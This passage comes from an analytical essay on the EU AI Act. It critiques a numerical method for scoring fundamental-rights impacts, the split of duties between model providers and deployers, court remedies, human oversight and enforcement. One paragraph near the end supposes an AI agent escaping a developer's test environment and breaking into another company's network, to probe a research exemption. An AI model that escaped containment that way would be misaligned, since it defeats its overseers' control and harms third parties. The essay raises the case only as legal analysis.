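The thresholds need as much revision as the marks, because a more realistic likelihood would not be enough to change the outcome. If the other marks stay the same, dignity reaches the threshold of 50 only with a likelihood of 10, the top of the range that the method calls "almost certain". At 9, the score is 47.1 and LoanLens still passes.

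Averaging can also hide a serious problem in one section of the questionnaire. After deployment, the assessor adds a section on ownership and control, which gets the worst possible mark of 10. Because it is one of seven sections, it raises the QRI by only one point and each right's final score by three. The method requires a detailed explanation of any section with such a high mark, which is a useful safeguard, but the system still passes.

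The choice of rights is harder to defend. The co-authors score nine, including property, the freedom to conduct a business, and the right to marry. They leave out privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, which a lawyer would probably examine first in a credit-scoring case. Yet in their summary they list privacy and non-discrimination among the rights that the LoanLens assessment quantifies. A separate DPIA might explain why they omit data protection, but not why they omit non-discrimination, since the questionnaire identifies women, foreigners and people with disabilities as groups at risk of bias.

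The right to liberty and security (Article 6) is among the nine, on the reasoning that credit gives people access to services they need for a free and secure life. But Article 6 of the Charter mainly concerns arrest and detention. Pollicino himself noted in 2026 that this right lacks direct horizontal effect, so a rejected applicant could not rely on it directly against a private bank. An impact assessment may reasonably also cover rights on which people cannot sue, but it is odd to score liberty and omit non-discrimination, which does have direct horizontal effect.

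The published results also contain a small arithmetical error. For family and professional life (Article 33), severity is 5 and probability after deployment is 1.5, so the impact should be 7.5. The results give 6.75, which is the correct figure for the rights of the elderly. Correcting the error raises the final score from 17.03 to 17.55 but does not change the outcome.

Seven of the ten co-authors list the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo as their affiliation in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*. The others are Pollicino, his Bocconi colleague Federica Paolucci, and Giovanni De Gregorio of the Católica law school in Lisbon. Another Intesa employee helped design LoanLens, according to the acknowledgements. The bank's staff know how lending works, which makes the example more realistic. But banks that score credit will have to make these assessments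 themselves, and they would benefit from a method that their systems can easily pass. Nothing indicates that this interest influenced the marks, though it is a good reason for people outside the industry to test FRIAct on a real system, preferably one that has already harmed people.

### Ratings in words

Mantelero, who teaches law at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed the main alternative. He examined the origins of Article 27 and the criteria that a model assessment should meet (Mantelero, 2024). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for researchers applying for EU funding. The Commission's research department published it as advice, not official guidance.

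As Rijo describes the method, the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to repair. Mantelero neither uses numerical scores nor averages across rights. A free tool that the Catalan data protection authority released in October 2026 also rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

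Mantelero's method has the advantage of accounting for the number of people affected. Pollicino and his co-authors mention "population exposure" in their introduction, but none of their formulas includes it, so a bank that assesses five hundred applicants a year would get the same score as one that assesses five million.

Pollicino and his co-authors use numbers for practical reasons. They want different organisations to repeat the assessment in the same way, and a company eventually has to decide whether to go ahead. Numbers also make it easier to see whether a system has become riskier since the last assessment. In FRIAct, anyone can trace a score back to the marks behind it, which makes it easier to check than a bare rating of "low". The problems with LoanLens are visible only because the co-authors published their working.

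Most of the numbers in FRIAct are judgments, but the formulas treat them as measurements. The co-authors call the method "semi-quantitative" and describe only robustness as truly quantitative. An intensity of 10 with an effort of 2 gives the same severity as a 6 for both, although a grave harm that is easy to repair is not obviously equal to a moderate harm that is fairly hard to repair. Mantelero's ratings avoid this false precision but still depend on judgment. An assessor who trusts the loan officers completely would rate the likelihood as low under his method too.

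FRIAct would improve if banks based the likelihood score on measurements where they can. A bank could have independent reviewers check a sample of refusals, count the wrongful ones its officers missed, and compare the results for men and women or for citizens and foreigners.

Better data would not settle who decides what is acceptable. Smuha and Yeung's objection to letting providers decide this also applies to a bank that chooses its own marks and thresholds. Nor does FRIAct resolve the co-authors' own complaint that Article 27 lacks a rule for balancing rights. It scores each right separately but provides no way to determine which should prevail when they conflict, or whether the bank could achieve its aim with less harm. A court applying the Charter's proportionality test would have to answer both questions and would not get much help from a score of 13.5.

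## General-purpose models, remedies and enforcement

A bank that adds a chatbot to its loan process usually relies on a generative model made by another company. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Pollicino and nine co-authors describe a "double track" for such cases. The model's provider assesses the model under Article 55, and the bank, as deployer, assesses its use under Article 27.

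### Which uses get which assessment

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The provider must test the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and secure the model against attack. These duties do not depend on what customers do with the model, so a use can fall under both assessments, only one, or neither.

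| Use | Article 55 assessment by the model's provider | FRIA by the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A bank scores loan applicants with a system built on a systemic-risk model | Yes | Yes |
| A supermarket chain screens job applicants with a system built on the same model | Yes | No |
| A bank scores loan applicants with a small model trained only on repayment records | No | Yes |
| An online shop filters spam with a small model | No | No |

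At one point, the co-authors say that a deployer must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) whenever the system's purpose is high-risk under Annex III. The supermarket's case does not fit that statement, and elsewhere they correctly limit the duty to certain deployers.

They also call the Article 55 assessment a "conformity assessment", which is a different procedure. Under Article 43, as their footnotes indicate, a conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model assesses its risks continuously, but nobody has to certify the model before release.

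The same problem can go undetected on both tracks. Suppose a model ranks CVs with foreign-sounding names slightly lower. The supermarket makes no FRIA, and the model's provider is looking for larger dangers. The July 2025 code of practice requires its signatories to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, though signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights. The co-authors likewise find that Article 55 protects fundamental rights only indirectly.

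The company that builds the CV-screening system still has to look for the bias. From December 2027, Article 25 will require it to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, applies this requirement even to suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. The supermarket is not a party to that agreement and depends on what the company passes on.

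### Did scandals produce the rules?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, Pollicino argues that EU lawmakers tend to act only after a specific harm comes to light. One of his examples is COMPAS, American software for predicting reoffending that disproportionately rated Black defendants as high-risk. Another is Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from social media for a facial recognition database. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €20 million in 2022.

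His most recent example is the same Italian authority's temporary ban on ChatGPT, imposed on 30 March 2023. The authority objected to OpenAI's collection of personal data for training and to the lack of age checks. Pollicino writes that the ban directly influenced the later addition of rules on general-purpose models to the draft Act.

The chronology does not support such a direct link. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the draft on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's public release and almost four months before the ban. That text already had a separate title on general-purpose AI. It would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to work out how.

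The ban may still have influenced the form of the rules. Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on the makers of the underlying models, and negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk tier that December. But ChatGPT was already popular across Europe by then, so it is hard to separate the ban's effect from that of the product's success. The paper with nine co-authors gives the more cautious explanation that lawmakers reacted to the spread of generative AI and the attention it attracted. Clearview fits Pollicino's account better, because the Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban scraping faces and the final Act does.

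Pollicino concludes that lawmakers should set duties for the whole life of a system, starting with its design. The ChatGPT case supports his conclusion for a reason he does not mention. The Italian authority could act four months after the product's release because the GDPR, a general law, had applied since 2018.

### Can people challenge a decision in court?

In the *BioLaw Journal* essay, Pollicino criticizes the Act for neglecting effective remedies, although it contains rights to information and duties to explain. He finds it uncertain whether people can go to court over automated decisions that significantly affect their lives. He considers this access to court the real test of whether the Act meets European constitutional standards. Without such remedies, he argues, its guarantees may have no effect in practice.

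Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The GDPR goes much further, letting people take a data protection authority to court for ignoring their complaint, sue the company directly and claim compensation.

Article 86 is more useful to someone in a dispute. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system and the decision seriously affects a person, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right also covers decisions in which a human took part. A rejected borrower could use the explanation as evidence in a discrimination case, but Article 86 does not entitle the borrower to a new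 decision.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define those systems. A bank could plausibly argue that it owes no explanation before December 2027.

Pollicino also overlooks a route to court that the Act does open. The Act adds itself to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions. They could sue a lender whose breach of the Act harms many borrowers. Job applicants would gain little, since they are not consumers.

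Individuals have stronger rights under the GDPR, largely because of two judgments of the Court of Justice. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, the person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

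In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result. If the agency invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides what the customer may see.

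Pollicino worries that the GDPR's promise of "meaningful information" allows formal explanations from which no court could reconstruct the decision. He wants explanations that a person without technical training can understand and use to contest the result. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court has required something close to this, but his 2026 article discusses only the earlier *SCHUFA* case. This criticism is fair of the AI Act, but EU law as a whole gives people more than he suggests.

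### When a human only signs off

Pollicino draws from *SCHUFA* the general principle that "labels are secondary to effects". If a score settles the outcome in practice, the law should treat the process as automated, even if an employee formally makes the decision. Otherwise, a company could avoid the safeguards by having someone click "approve".

The Court classified the agency's score as the decision, which made the agency responsible for the safeguards. Pollicino goes slightly further and applies the idea to the whole process, including the company that uses the score. This makes sense because the company controls how much time and freedom its staff have, but the Court did not decide that point.

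Pollicino makes the same argument about human oversight. In his view, a human reviewer is a safeguard only if they have the training, tools and authority to question the system and refuse its advice. For example, a loan officer who has ninety seconds for each file and sees a score without reasons may be legally free to disagree but has no realistic basis for doing so. Pollicino also cites a 2024 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court on a judge who used a language model to help draft a decision. The court accepted AI as an aid to judicial reasoning but not as a replacement for it.

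The Act already includes much of what Pollicino asks for. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Proving that the oversight works is harder. An officer who follows 98 of 100 recommendations may be approving them without thought, or the system may be good. A bank could find out by occasionally inserting wrong scores into test files and counting how many its officers catch.

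P.Sol.'s *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act* describes draft Italian decrees that would void employment decisions, including dismissals, that employers base solely on automated processing. A worker could then have a dismissal annulled, which is the kind of remedy Pollicino finds missing. But if courts read "solely" literally, a manager's signature would be enough to keep the dismissal valid. Under Pollicino's approach, the court would ask whether the manager had really considered the case.

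### What effective enforcement would take

Few people will go to court over a refused phone contract, so enforcement depends heavily on the authorities. In his section of the 2026 article with Monti, Pollicino reviews several years of reports by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. In 2019 the agency asked for independent oversight of police facial recognition and remedies for people whom the technology misidentifies. In 2020 it found that people struggled to understand and challenge decisions involving AI, and suggested that public bodies and companies should have to tell those seeking redress how their systems work. In 2022 and again in 2025 it called for independent supervisors with enough resources and expertise in fundamental rights. It wanted governments to build on existing institutions such as equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities.

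Pollicino concludes from the similarities between these reports and the Act that the Agency influenced the law indirectly. The Commission's impact assessment provides some direct evidence for this, since it used the 2020 report and named the Agency among those who had proposed stronger checks on risks to rights. The similarities are weaker evidence, because other organisations made similar demands and Pollicino himself finds few references to the Agency in Parliament's debates.

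His own proposals go further than supervision by well-funded authorities. In the 2026 article on the rule of law, he calls for:

- outside audits, with enough technical access to examine a system properly
- interim measures and rapid disclosure, so that help comes before the harm is done
- possibly a presumption that puts the burden of proof on those who design, integrate or operate a system
- sanctions that hurt when failures are systemic

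The Act partly covers the first two. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. But the Act does not require regular outside audits, whereas the DSA requires the largest platforms to have one every year. National authorities can order provisional restrictions on a high-risk system, but a person harmed by the system has no right under the Act to demand them.

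The EU has moved away from Pollicino's position on the burden of proof. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help victims obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused their loss, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stricter product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and make some claims easier to prove. But they deal with injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone whom a hiring tool had unfairly rejected.

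The maximum fine for using or selling a banned system is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, which is lower than the GDPR's maximum of 4%.

### The supervisors so far

The Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. The Digital Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

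It is unclear how far those powers cover a company's own testing, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment and broke into another company's network. The developer could argue that the exemption covers the test. The Commission could reply that it excludes testing in real-world conditions, although the developer never meant the agent to leave the test environment. If the developer were right, the Act would leave a serious gap in the supervision from design onwards that Pollicino wants.

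National supervision is less advanced. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the high-risk rules and those that approve certification bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, reports that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both and six had named neither. Hungary had made a government minister its market surveillance authority, which is hard to reconcile with the Agency's call for independence. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency, which Pollicino advises.

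Member states also had to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, by 2 November 2024. Six months after the deadline, Homo Digitalis (2025) counted 210 of them in 25 countries. The other two countries, Italy and Hungary, had named none (Kroet, 2025, *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*). Italy had still not sent its list in January 2026 (Sacchetto and Carrer, 2026, *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*). By June all 27 countries had complied, and Italy's list had five bodies.

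Those numbers don't cover staff or budgets. The rights bodies can request documentation of high-risk systems under the Act, but since the Digital Omnibus they do so through the market surveillance authority. They can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it. In a country without a market surveillance authority, an equality body investigating a hiring tool could rely only on those other laws.

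### Too much power for the Commission?

Pollicino wants the rules on systemic risk to be enforceable public law. Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, worries that such rules already give companies and the Commission too much political power. Both the DSA and the AI Act require them to protect broad interests, such as public security and "society as a whole", which the legislators did not define. Companies and the Commission then have to decide how much freedom to give up for that protection.

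For example, a model's provider might block requests for political advertising before an election. This could reduce manipulation but also stop a small party from using a cheap campaign tool. If the Commission considers the safeguard too weak, it can press for a stricter one. Palumbo argues that the Court of Justice reserves such choices for the legislature when they involve controversial conflicts of interest or serious interference with rights. He cites a case in which the Court held that legislators had to decide what powers coast guards should have over people they intercept at sea.

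The code of practice narrows this discretion by specifying some of the risks, but the legislature did not write it. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by implementing act, a procedure in which member states vote. The stated reason was the codes' limited legal effect. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Pollicino's proposals would make this problem harder to solve, because stronger sanctions make the Commission's view of acceptable risk matter more. He made a similar objection to *Google Spain*, which left a private company to balance rights. Outside audits and published reasons would make the Commission's choices easier to challenge, but only clearer legislation would return the most political choices to Parliament and the Council.

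Pollicino leaves open whether the new regime will bring a "constitutional restoration", in which people can again learn why a decision was made and contest it, or become a compliance exercise that makes opaque systems look legitimate. He thinks this depends on whether supervisors have the expertise and authority to examine these systems, and whether courts continue to judge the systems by their effects.
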